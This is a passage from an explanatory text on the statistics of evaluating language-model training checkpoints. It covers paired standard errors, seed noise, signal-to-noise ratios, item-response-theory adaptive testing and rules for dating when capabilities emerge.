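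The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because all the checkpoints answered the same questions. A researcher with the individual answers can do better. If b questions went from wrong to right between two checkpoints and c went from right to wrong, the gain is (b − c)/N and its standard error is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose a later checkpoint gets eight more of the 50 questions right, a gain of 16 points. If it got eight questions right that the earlier checkpoint missed and lost none, the standard error is 5.2 points and the gain is convincing. If it gained 16 and lost eight, the standard error is 9.5 points and the gain could easily be chance. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't make this check if a developer publishes only the totals.

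Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied such paired comparisons to well over 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, two typical models at about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired test calls the difference significant, and by 8 points with a paired test. If each model also answers every problem many times and the researcher averages the results, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging helps because the total variance has two parts:

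total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

Repeating each question reduces only the noise from variation in the model's answers. Wang also points out that the noise from the choice of questions is invisible in a learning curve. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so an unlucky sample distorts the whole curve without making it any rougher. *ZGCM-1* attributes the wobble in its 50-question curves to sampling noise, but the sample of questions never changed. The wobble came from questions that the model barely answered or barely missed, each of which moved the score by two points when its result flipped.

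### Neighbouring checkpoints, seeds and data order

Scores move between neighbouring checkpoints because each batch of text changes the weights a little, which is enough to flip borderline answers. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed 1B models through their last 30 checkpoints, when the models were learning very little. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, still ranged over 1.7 points.

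Averaging over several checkpoints reduces this noise. Wang gives the example of two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 real software bugs. One run scored higher at every step, but a paired comparison at a single checkpoint put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

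Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a different model. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues differed only in their starting weights, yet their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), 0.8 on ARC Challenge and 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. On five of their 14 tests, including TriviaQA and MATH, the standard deviation across seeds exceeds the standard error from question sampling. Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95% confidence interval from question sampling, but they are comparing one standard deviation with an interval that extends nearly two standard errors either side of the score.

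Fine-tuning can make scores noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the random seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question test.

The data order matters about as much as the starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss over five runs of a 300M model. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. It seems that any small disturbance is enough to change the course of training, and a second one adds little. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the small differences between these figures aren't meaningful. Keeping the data order fixed therefore doesn't remove the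 noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) kept it fixed for 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, and the models' benchmark scores still varied substantially from seed to seed.

Few developers can afford to repeat a large run, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to estimate how much scores vary between runs. They trained ten 1B models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more across starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). One run can therefore show which tests are unreliable, but not how large the seed variation is, because the two kinds of variation can be strongly correlated and still differ in size.

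### Signal and noise

A noisy test can still be useful if the models it compares are far enough apart. Heineman and colleagues turned this idea into a ratio and checked it on 30 benchmarks and 465 models (375 according to the abstract), a count that includes 120 late checkpoints from four OLMo 2 runs. The signal is the largest gap between any two models of similar training compute, divided by their mean score:

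signal = max |m_j − m_k| / m̄

The noise is the standard deviation of one model's last n checkpoint scores, divided by the mean of those scores:

noise = √( Σ_i (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. If a group of models averages 45% and ranges from 40% to 50%, the signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If one model's last five checkpoints score 44%, 46%, 45%, 44% and 46%, their standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so the noise is 1/45, or 0.022, and the ratio is 10.

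Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a higher signal-to-noise ratio leads to better decisions. They used models trained on 25 text collections, which make 300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the collection that was better for small models (60M to 750M parameters) was also better for 1B models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs where the two sizes agreed, and chance alone would give 50%. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well across benchmarks. Their ratio correlated with it at 0.79, which still leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

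Long tests did not always have high ratios. A set of about 30,000 machine-written questions had the most checkpoint noise of any benchmark in one comparison, and 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave better decisions than all of MMLU. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Bad questions may be part of the reason. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions are known to contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

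The ratio also changes with model size. Between models of about 1.5B and about 32B parameters, it fell from 39.8 to 8.2 for HellaSwag but rose from 0.9 to 4.3 for a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A ratio measured at one model size may not hold at another, which is one reason to match a test's difficulty to the checkpoint.

Averaging the scores of the last five checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, improved decision accuracy when using 60M models to predict the ranking of 1B models. On the 30-task average, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3% with bits per byte and from 62.2% to 77.3% with the ordinary scores. Gains on single benchmarks were much smaller, and accuracy fell slightly on a few. Unlike averaging the weights, averaging the scores produces no new model.

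Switching from the ordinary score to bits per byte had larger effects. In the table, decision accuracy is for using 150M models to predict 1B models, and prediction error is the percentage error when using smaller models to forecast a 13B model's score. MBPP contains short programming tasks, SQuAD contains questions about a passage, and Jeopardy contains quiz clues. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary score, then the result for bits per byte.

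| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Prediction error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 3.6 → 5.9 |

Bits per byte helps most in mathematics and coding, where small models solve so few problems that their ordinary scores are mostly noise. Overall, it improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks and reduced prediction error on 73%. On SQuAD and Jeopardy, however, prediction error rose sharply despite a better signal-to-noise ratio. Part of that increase arises because the error is measured relative to the actual score. The 13B model's bits per byte on SQuAD works out at only about 0.15, so a miss of 0.05 counts as an error of about a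 third. This does not explain the result on CommonsenseQA, where decision accuracy fell although the signal-to-noise ratio rose almost eightfold.

Decision accuracy uses the same score to rank the small models and the large ones. The 95.3% for MBPP therefore means that bits per byte in a 150M model is a good guide to bits per byte in a 1B model. A developer who cares whether the programs run has to check that separately.

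### What one checkpoint can hide

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single checkpoint can be. The researchers "pre-pretrained" models, training them for 500 steps on artificial sequences, mainly of interleaved brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had argued that this teaches a model something about the structure of grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the idea with BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

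At step 10,000, the end of the run, a 500M model trained on the SmolLM3 data mixture with the brackets scored 2.93 points higher on grammar than one without them. Averaged over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it scored 0.28 points lower, and it led at only two of the six. In six of the 12 combinations of model size and data, the measured effect of the brackets on grammar was positive at the final checkpoint and negative on average, or the reverse. For the mean score on ten general benchmarks, the direction of the effect was always the same by both measures, and the brackets usually helped.

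More questions would not have solved this. BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so by the formula above its sampling error is under 0.2 points. Yet in a longer run of a 3B model, the brackets raised the BLiMP score by 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens and lowered it by 15.5 after 100 billion.

Step 10,000 was also the only checkpoint with a finished cooldown, so the average mixes two stages of the learning rate schedule. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the comparison after leaving that checkpoint out of the average, and the sign still flipped in five of the 12 cases.

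Averaging over checkpoints doesn't protect against an unusual seed. On a test of recalling a list of nouns from earlier in a text, one 3B model with the brackets had a loss 0.073 lower than its counterpart without them, a difference of about three times the standard deviation between its checkpoints. In two more pairs with new seeds, the loss with the brackets was 0.040 lower in one and 0.014 higher in the other.

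### A procedure for comparing two checkpoints

1. Fix the questions, prompt, answer format and scoring rule before looking at the results, and use them for every checkpoint. If an early checkpoint is at chance on multiple choice or at zero on free answers, add a cloze or bits-per-byte version from the start of the curve.

2. Compare the checkpoints question by question. Count the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and calculate the paired standard error. Treat a difference of less than two standard errors as unresolved.

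3. Average the scores of about five checkpoints around each point, all from the same phase of the learning rate schedule, and see whether the difference survives. Five are enough for an average but give a poor estimate of the noise itself. On most benchmarks that Heineman and colleagues checked, a five-checkpoint estimate came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value less than half the time, while 20 checkpoints were usually enough.

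4. Decide whether the claim is about one run or about a recipe. To say that a particular model improved between two dates, one run is enough. To say that a dataset or training method caused the improvement, repeat both versions with at least three seeds. If that costs too much, compare the difference with published seed variation for a similar model and test, and present the result as provisional.

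5. Count the comparisons. The *ZGCM-1* developers reported 11 benchmarks at 54 checkpoints, which makes 583 steps between neighbours. Even if nothing had changed, about 29 of those steps would pass a test with a 5% error rate. A change picked out from a chart because it looks large needs confirmation on new questions or in another run.

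## Matching the difficulty of the test to the checkpoint

A question can distinguish two checkpoints only if one is noticeably more likely to answer it correctly. Early in training, most benchmark questions are too hard for that, and by the end many are too easy. A fixed set of questions therefore measures one part of a training run well and the rest badly. One remedy, borrowed from educational testing, is to give each checkpoint questions close to its level.

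### Floors and ceilings

On a test of 100 four-option questions, a checkpoint that has learned none of the answers scores about 25 by chance. If it learns four answers with more training, its expected score rises only to 28, because it was already getting about one of those four right by chance. The standard error at that level is 4.3 points, so the gain is too small to detect. This floor effect helps explain why standard MMLU scores stay flat early in training.

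A checkpoint that already gets 96 questions right has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. It can improve on only four more questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's labels are wrong, so even a model that knew all the material would probably score below 100%.

Developers can avoid the least suitable benchmarks. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes keeping a benchmark for pretraining only if its scores were stable over the run and consistent with results after post-training. The developers reworked the others, for example into fill-in-the-blank questions. This helps when tests are too hard for early checkpoints, but a test with stable scores throughout the run can still be too easy for the final checkpoints.

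### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory puts models and questions on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty, meaning the ability at which the model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. The scale has no natural unit, so researchers usually set 0 at the average ability of the models used to fit it, with a standard deviation of about 1.

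Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down the model's ability:

I(θ) = a² p (1 − p)

The information is largest when the model's ability θ equals the question's difficulty b, where the answer is hardest to predict. For a question with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, the information at ability 0 is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. At ability 3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.989 and the information is only 0.024. It would take 23 such questions to get as much information about the stronger model as one question gives about the weaker one.

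The formula assumes that a hopeless model gets nothing right, which is false for multiple choice. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, add a third parameter, c, for the chance of success at very low ability:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The table shows what guessing does to the question above if c is 0.25.

| Ability | Chance of a correct answer, no guessing | Information, no guessing | Information, 25% guessing |
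|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.0008 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

Guessing removes about a quarter of the information at ability 3 and nearly all of it at −3. A multiple-choice test therefore measures very weak models much less precisely than very strong ones, which is a problem for studying early checkpoints. Including the third parameter, which accounts for guessing, has had mixed results in practice. Li and colleagues found that it clearly helped on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but on four other benchmarks the simpler model without it sometimes estimated ability slightly better, often with a longer test.

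*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the sum of the information from all the questions the test information function. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of this sum. Fifty copies of the example question, without guessing, give a standard error of 0.19 at ability 0 and 0.90 at ability 3. If a researcher can tolerate an error of up to 0.3, the test is precise enough for abilities between about −1.4 and 1.4, which is its evaluation zone. A model can enter this zone and later leave it during training.

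To estimate a model's ability, researchers hold a and b fixed and look for the θ that best explains which questions it got right. Two models with equal accuracy can get different estimates. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on hard questions, which raised its estimate because those questions were also more discriminating. In the two-parameter model, difficulty alone gives a question no extra weight. When two language models answer the same questions, the estimate is higher for the one whose correctly answered questions have the greater total discrimination.

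Li and colleagues also observe that weak models with accuracies between 10% and 15% spread out between about −3 and −1 in ability. The ability scale stretches at the extremes, but the standard error grows there too, so the wider spread is useful only if the test has questions that can distinguish between models at that level.

### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test picks each question in the light of the answers so far. The procedure used by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, runs as follows:

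1. Collect the right and wrong answers of many existing models on the whole benchmark, and use them to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. This calibration happens once.
2. Give the checkpoint a first question suited to a model of average ability. It is the same question for every checkpoint.
3. Mark the answer and re-estimate the checkpoint's ability.
4. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused question at the new estimate, and ask the question with the most.
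5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the checkpoint has answered a set number of questions.
6. Report the final ability estimate instead of the percentage correct.

Suppose every question has discrimination 1.5 and the ability estimate starts from a standard normal prior. A right answer at difficulty 0 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.49, so the next question has a difficulty of about 0.5. If the checkpoint gets that one wrong, the estimate drops to 0.13.

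Li and colleagues change this method in two ways. They choose each question at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't rely on one type of question. They also stop when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, but always ask at least 30 questions and at most 500. With their strictest limit, they needed an average of 41 questions from a HellaSwag bank of 5,600.

In adaptive testing, two checkpoints don't answer exactly the same questions, so a researcher can't compare them by counting the answers that flipped, as with a fixed test. The comparison has to use the two ability estimates and their standard errors. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.28, and a gap below about 0.57 is too small to distinguish from noise. That threshold should be slightly higher, because the usual formula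 for the standard error treats the estimated question difficulties as exact.

### Fluid Benchmarking on real training runs

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six pretraining runs: Amber-6.7B (73 checkpoints), OLMo1-7B (83), OLMo2-7B (94), Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B (78 each) and K2-65B (61). They used six benchmarks, giving 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs and over 13 million marked answers. They calibrated the method on 102 pretrained models from a public leaderboard, excluding post-trained models and any from the same families as the six test models. Each benchmark had its own ability scale.

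They measured noise by the distance a learning curve travels, up and down, relative to its net change over n checkpoints:

variation = n/(n − 1) × Σ|x_{t+1} − x_t| / |x_n − x_1|

A curve that only rises has a value of about 1. The average was 19.1 with 50 random questions scored by accuracy, and 6.5 with 50 adaptively chosen questions. The table also gives rank distance, which measures how badly a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that tests the same capability, and steadiness, which is the rank correlation between scores and training time.

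| Measure | Questions | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation (lower is better) | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The middle column separates the effects of the method's two parts. Switching from accuracy to ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in variation.

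The variation figures can mislead because the measure divides by the net change, so it becomes very large when a model hardly improves. At 100 questions, the variation on MMLU was 49.7 with random questions and 6.3 with Fluid Benchmarking. Without MMLU, the averages are 13.8 and 6.0, which is still a large difference. Dividing by a small net change probably also explains why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, worse than accuracy on a random 500 questions, since sampling noise can't account for that result.

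Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training run, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions was already high and showed no consistent rise, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptive questions kept climbing to the end. The model was still improving, but mostly on questions that make up a small part of a random sample. Over the whole run, steadiness was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for ability. The change of scale alone doesn't seem to explain this difference. In the 100-question comparison on HellaSwag, averaged over the six models, random questions gave a steadiness of 0.88 whether scored by accuracy or by ability, while adaptive questions gave 0.98.

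The number of questions needed also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, that took around 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed test of 50 questions would have been longer than necessary at the start and too short midway through.

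Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions on MMLU. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. The algorithm avoids questions with low discrimination, and questions with a wrong answer key tend to be among them. Adaptive selection also reduces the number of questions needed outside pretraining. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on six benchmarks, it matched the full-benchmark ranking of models with substantially fewer questions than random selection needed.

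### The objection that item response theory adds noise

A year earlier, Madaan and colleagues had warned of a "false promise" in item response theory. They tried tinyBenchmarks, which uses the theory to pick 100 fixed questions per benchmark, on their ten 7B training runs. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points with all the questions to 2.06 with the selected 100, and to 2.42 with the method's own correction. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.41 to 1.16 and 1.49, respectively. The learning curves also became less steady. In a comparison of 70 models, using the small sets reversed up to 12% of the pairwise rankings.

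Part of this is due to the test being shorter, since a random 100 questions would also be noisier than all 10,042 in HellaSwag. But Hofmann and colleagues compared tests of equal length and still found tinyBenchmarks noisier, with a variation of 30.5 against 19.8 for 100 random questions. They accept the objection to fixed subsets but attribute the problem to giving every model the same subset, and their HellaSwag results support this. With 100 random questions, switching from accuracy to ability raised the variation from 3.8 to 12.0, and choosing the questions adaptively then brought it down to 2.0.

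The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because Madaan and colleagues compared ten runs with different seeds at the same point in training, while Hofmann and colleagues followed single runs from checkpoint to checkpoint. Noise between seeds and noise between checkpoints tend to be correlated, so Fluid Benchmarking probably reduces seed noise as well, but only repeated runs could confirm this.

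Madaan and colleagues also found that a question's discrimination can change as models improve, which is a harder problem to address. They calculated each question's discrimination on weaker models, then again on the 14 best of their 70 models. Questions that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones, and some that had looked useless because every weaker model failed them turned out to be informative. Adapting the test to the model doesn't help if the discriminations were calculated on weaker models and no longer hold.

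### Difficulties borrowed from finished models

Every adaptive test relies on its calibration. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) points out that the method can't be applied to a new benchmark until enough models have answered it in full. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that estimates from a small group of models can be distorted because the models' answers don't vary enough.

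The deeper problem for checkpoints is that the calibration models have finished training. An early checkpoint of a 7B model may have different strengths from a finished small model with the same score. If the checkpoint hasn't learned to connect letters with answer options, for instance, every lettered multiple-choice question is about equally hard for it, whatever the subject.

The available tests of this assumption all use finished models. Li and colleagues withheld 321 models of the Mixtral family from calibration on ARC, a school science test, and the average error in ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091 under their strictest stopping rule. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error rose to 0.126. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) assessed 11 methods that predict a full-benchmark score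 from a subset of questions. Across 19 benchmarks, it found that these methods performed markedly worse when the new models were stronger than those used for calibration. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) calibrated on weaker models and tested on the top 30%. In its hardest setting, averaging scores on a random sample of questions beat every method but one.

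These results are a reason for caution about late checkpoints that are more capable than the calibration models, but they provide little evidence about early checkpoints, which are less capable than those models. To check whether the difficulty estimates fit early checkpoints, a researcher can run a few of them on the whole benchmark and group the questions by predicted chance of success. If a checkpoint correctly answers only half of the questions with a predicted chance of 70%, the estimates don't fit and need to be redone with checkpoints included in the calibration set.

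Even an otherwise sound calibration can't rank questions at the extremes of difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions no calibration model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. A model better than all the calibration models quickly reaches these questions, and their scores don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new models. Early checkpoints face a similar problem at the easy end, since questions that every calibration model solved can't be ranked either. Li and colleagues deleted any question that more than 95% of their models got right. That is sensible for comparing finished models, but it removes the questions most likely to show what an early checkpoint has learned.

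### One number for several skills

A single ability estimate assumes that a model which improves on one question improves at least a little on all of them. This assumption failed when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale to all six benchmarks. Amber's score on TruthfulQA fell during pretraining, but its estimated ability on that benchmark rose because the common scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general upward trend. The researchers therefore fitted each benchmark separately.

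Within one benchmark the problem is smaller but still present. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities per benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit. Paquin and Jain, using 1,000 models and all of MMLU, estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. Using two abilities instead of one still improved predictions of unseen answers. Despite the high correlation, about 22% of the top 50 models on the science and mathematics questions were missing from the top 50 by overall score.

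That correlation also comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that the two abilities grow together within one run. A mid-training stage full of mathematics could easily raise one without the other. Adaptive selection can make this worse, because the most informative questions may come from only a few subjects. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, warns that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, and Li and colleagues recommend explicitly balancing the content. For checkpoints, it is safest to use a separate scale for each skill that the training data might affect differently.

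### Gaps in the supply of questions

An adaptive test can only choose from existing questions, and some benchmarks have none at certain difficulties. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, and looked for gaps, or stretches with no questions. AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers often use to follow reinforcement learning, has a gap of 0.18, and its five largest gaps cover half the scale. HumanEval has a gap of 0.17 despite having 164 problems, so small size isn't the only cause.

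Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a benchmark may entirely miss an improvement confined to a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between its questions, however many times the model repeats the test. But in the item response model they use to estimate difficulty, higher ability raises the chance of success on every question, so questions on either side of a gap would show part of the gain. If the item response model is roughly right, a gap makes the measurement less precise but doesn't hide the improvement completely.

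They also fill the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions. A panel of models answers the new versions to establish their difficulty, and the search continues from the versions whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the gap. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Human experts still had to check the final questions.

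### The zone of proximal development

An evaluation zone describes what a test can measure. It differs from the "zone of proximal development" in educational psychology, which describes the learner. Lev Vygotsky used that term for the problems that a learner can't yet solve alone but can solve with suitable help. Teachers aim for this zone because easier problems teach nothing new and harder ones are out of reach.

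Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, apply the idea by treating worked examples in the prompt as the help. They sort questions into those a model solves without examples, those it solves only with them, and those it fails either way. The second group is the model's zone of proximal development, which they measure for eight Llama models on GSM8K and on a test of identifying an author's stance.

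The models largely agreed on which GSM8K questions they could solve alone, with an average overlap of 0.84, where 1 means that the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. Their zones overlapped by only 0.58, though some of that difference may come from the size of the sets, since two large sets overlap more by chance. On GSM8K, examples tended to help more with questions that were already easier for the model, while on the stance test they helped more with the harder ones. A researcher therefore can't identify the zone from difficulty alone and has to test the model with and without help.

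The result also depends on which examples the model is given. Cui and Sachan picked those that most raised the probability of the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. They regard the resulting zone as a lower bound, because better examples might exist. But on a test with three possible labels, examples picked this way could also make a model more likely to choose the right label without helping it understand the text, which would make the zone look too large.

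A simplified version of their model shows why the zone moves. Suppose help adds h points of ability on every question, and a checkpoint counts as solving a question when its chance of success is above one half. For a checkpoint with ability θ, the zone then runs from difficulty θ to θ + h. If h is 1 and training raises θ from 0 to 1.5, the zone moves from 0–1 to 1.5–2.5, and the two zones share no questions. h can also change during training, since a very early checkpoint may not have learned to use examples.

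Cui and Sachan say their method is less suited to following this movement across checkpoints. But when they used a zone estimate to order the fine-tuning data for an 8B model, the model usually learned faster and performed better at the end than with random order. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how caregivers keep revising their estimate of what a child can follow, even within one conversation. In its experiments, a large model adapted its language to a small one trained on 100 million words, but this brought only limited extra gains.

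Tracking the zone through training requires running the questions with and without help at each checkpoint. The rule for choosing the examples should stay the same across checkpoints, because otherwise the zone can move when only the help has changed.

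## Dating the arrival of a capability

A learning curve shows a score rising over billions of tokens. To say which of two tasks a model learned first, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single date, called the emergence point. They commonly use several different rules to choose this point, and these rules can put the same two tasks in opposite orders.

### Two curves and seven rules

Suppose a developer tests two tasks at five checkpoints:

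| Tokens (billions) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 20% | 55% | 62% | 70% | 85% |
| Task B | 10% | 30% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

An absolute threshold is a fixed score, and a capability's arrival date is the first checkpoint that reaches it. At a 50% threshold, A arrives first, at 100 billion tokens, and B arrives at 200 billion. At an 80% threshold, B still arrives at 200 billion, but A doesn't arrive until 800 billion.

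A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's best score on the task. Four fifths of the best score is 68% for A and 76% for B, which gives dates of 400 billion tokens for A and 200 billion for B. These dates depend on when training stops. If A's run had ended at 400 billion tokens, its best score would have been 70%, so its threshold would have been 56% and its date 200 billion tokens.

Another approach fits an S-shaped curve to all the scores and takes its midpoint:

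score(t) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−k (ln t − ln t_mid)))

Here L and U are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, k is its steepness and t_mid is the date. With L and U fixed at 0 and 100%, a straight-line fit to the log-odds of the scores puts both midpoints at about 137 billion tokens. But B's curve is steeper, rising from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in tokens, compared with about an eightyfold increase for A's. The fit for A is also poor and is off by 13 points at 100 billion tokens.

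The last type of rule requires the score to stay above a threshold at several successive checkpoints, and dates the ability to the first of them. This keeps a single lucky score from setting the date, but it can't confirm an ability that appears just before the run ends.

| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 100 | 200 | A |
| 80% correct | 800 | 200 | B |
| Half of best score | 100 | 200 | A |
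| 80% of best score | 400 | 200 | B |
| Midpoint of S-curve | 137 | 137 | Tie |
| 50% at three checkpoints in a row | 100 | 200 | A |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | Unconfirmed | 200 | B |

The order changes because the curves cross. If both scores rise steadily between 100 and 200 billion tokens, they meet at about 59%, so A reaches any lower score first and B reaches any higher score first. Someone who needs a particular level of reliability should use an absolute threshold at that level, as should a developer enforcing a capability limit.

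### Thresholds from research on children

Researchers who study how children learn to talk often have parents mark the words their child says on a checklist, and define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which 50% of children say it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this definition to language models, using 611 words from such a checklist. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, averaged over up to 512 occurrences in unseen text. They then fitted an S-curve to each word's surprisal over training and defined the word's age of acquisition as the step at which the curve passed halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

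This threshold is relative, and it can be low. In one of their models, the word "for" had a surprisal of 14.9 bits by chance and 4.4 bits at best. Halfway is 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. That is much better than guessing among some 30,000 tokens, but few people would say the model had learned the word. The comparison with children is also loose, because 50% of children is a share of a population, while the halfway point measures the progress of a single model.

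The same word shows why Chang and Bergen didn't use the midpoint of the fitted curve. Its scores covered only the lower part of the S-shaped curve, so the fit put the upper level at 156,753.5 bits and the midpoint at 10^−9.6 steps, a tiny fraction of the first step. Chang and Bergen used a 50% cutoff but also tried cutoffs at every 10%. Changing the cutoff moved the dates of individual words, but nearly all the effects they had found, such as frequent words being learned earlier, kept the same direction.

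Later studies found more learning curves that a single S-curve doesn't fit. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that learning often pauses once the model's surprisal for a word matches the word's overall frequency, and therefore fits two S-curves in succession. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) follows individual tokens in particular sentences, whose curves have peaks and dips that averaging would hide. It fits a curve of 25 straight segments to each token and uses the first time the curve crosses the halfway point as the date. These dates had an average correlation of 0.84 across five training runs.

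Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, argue that thresholds suit only curves that move mostly in one direction. In their small models, several measures of word knowledge did not follow such curves, including the surprisal measure from the 2021 study. They instead dated a word to the point where its measure settled close to its values at neighbouring checkpoints. Some measures never settled, which made dates hard to infer. Because a curve can settle at a poor level, this rule dates when a measure stabilises, which is not necessarily when the model has learned the word.

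A single date summarizes a steep learning curve better than a gradual one. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) fitted S-curves to words in models trained on 24 million words of speech to children. The steepness k clustered around 1, at which going from 10% to 90% of the way takes 81 times as much data, so a single date leaves out most of the model's curve. For children, the estimates of k were between 10.6 and 13.3. A single date is a reasonable summary of these curves, because the chance that a child says a given word goes from 10% to 90% while the child's age increases by only 40 to 50%.

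### Beginning to learn and being able to do it

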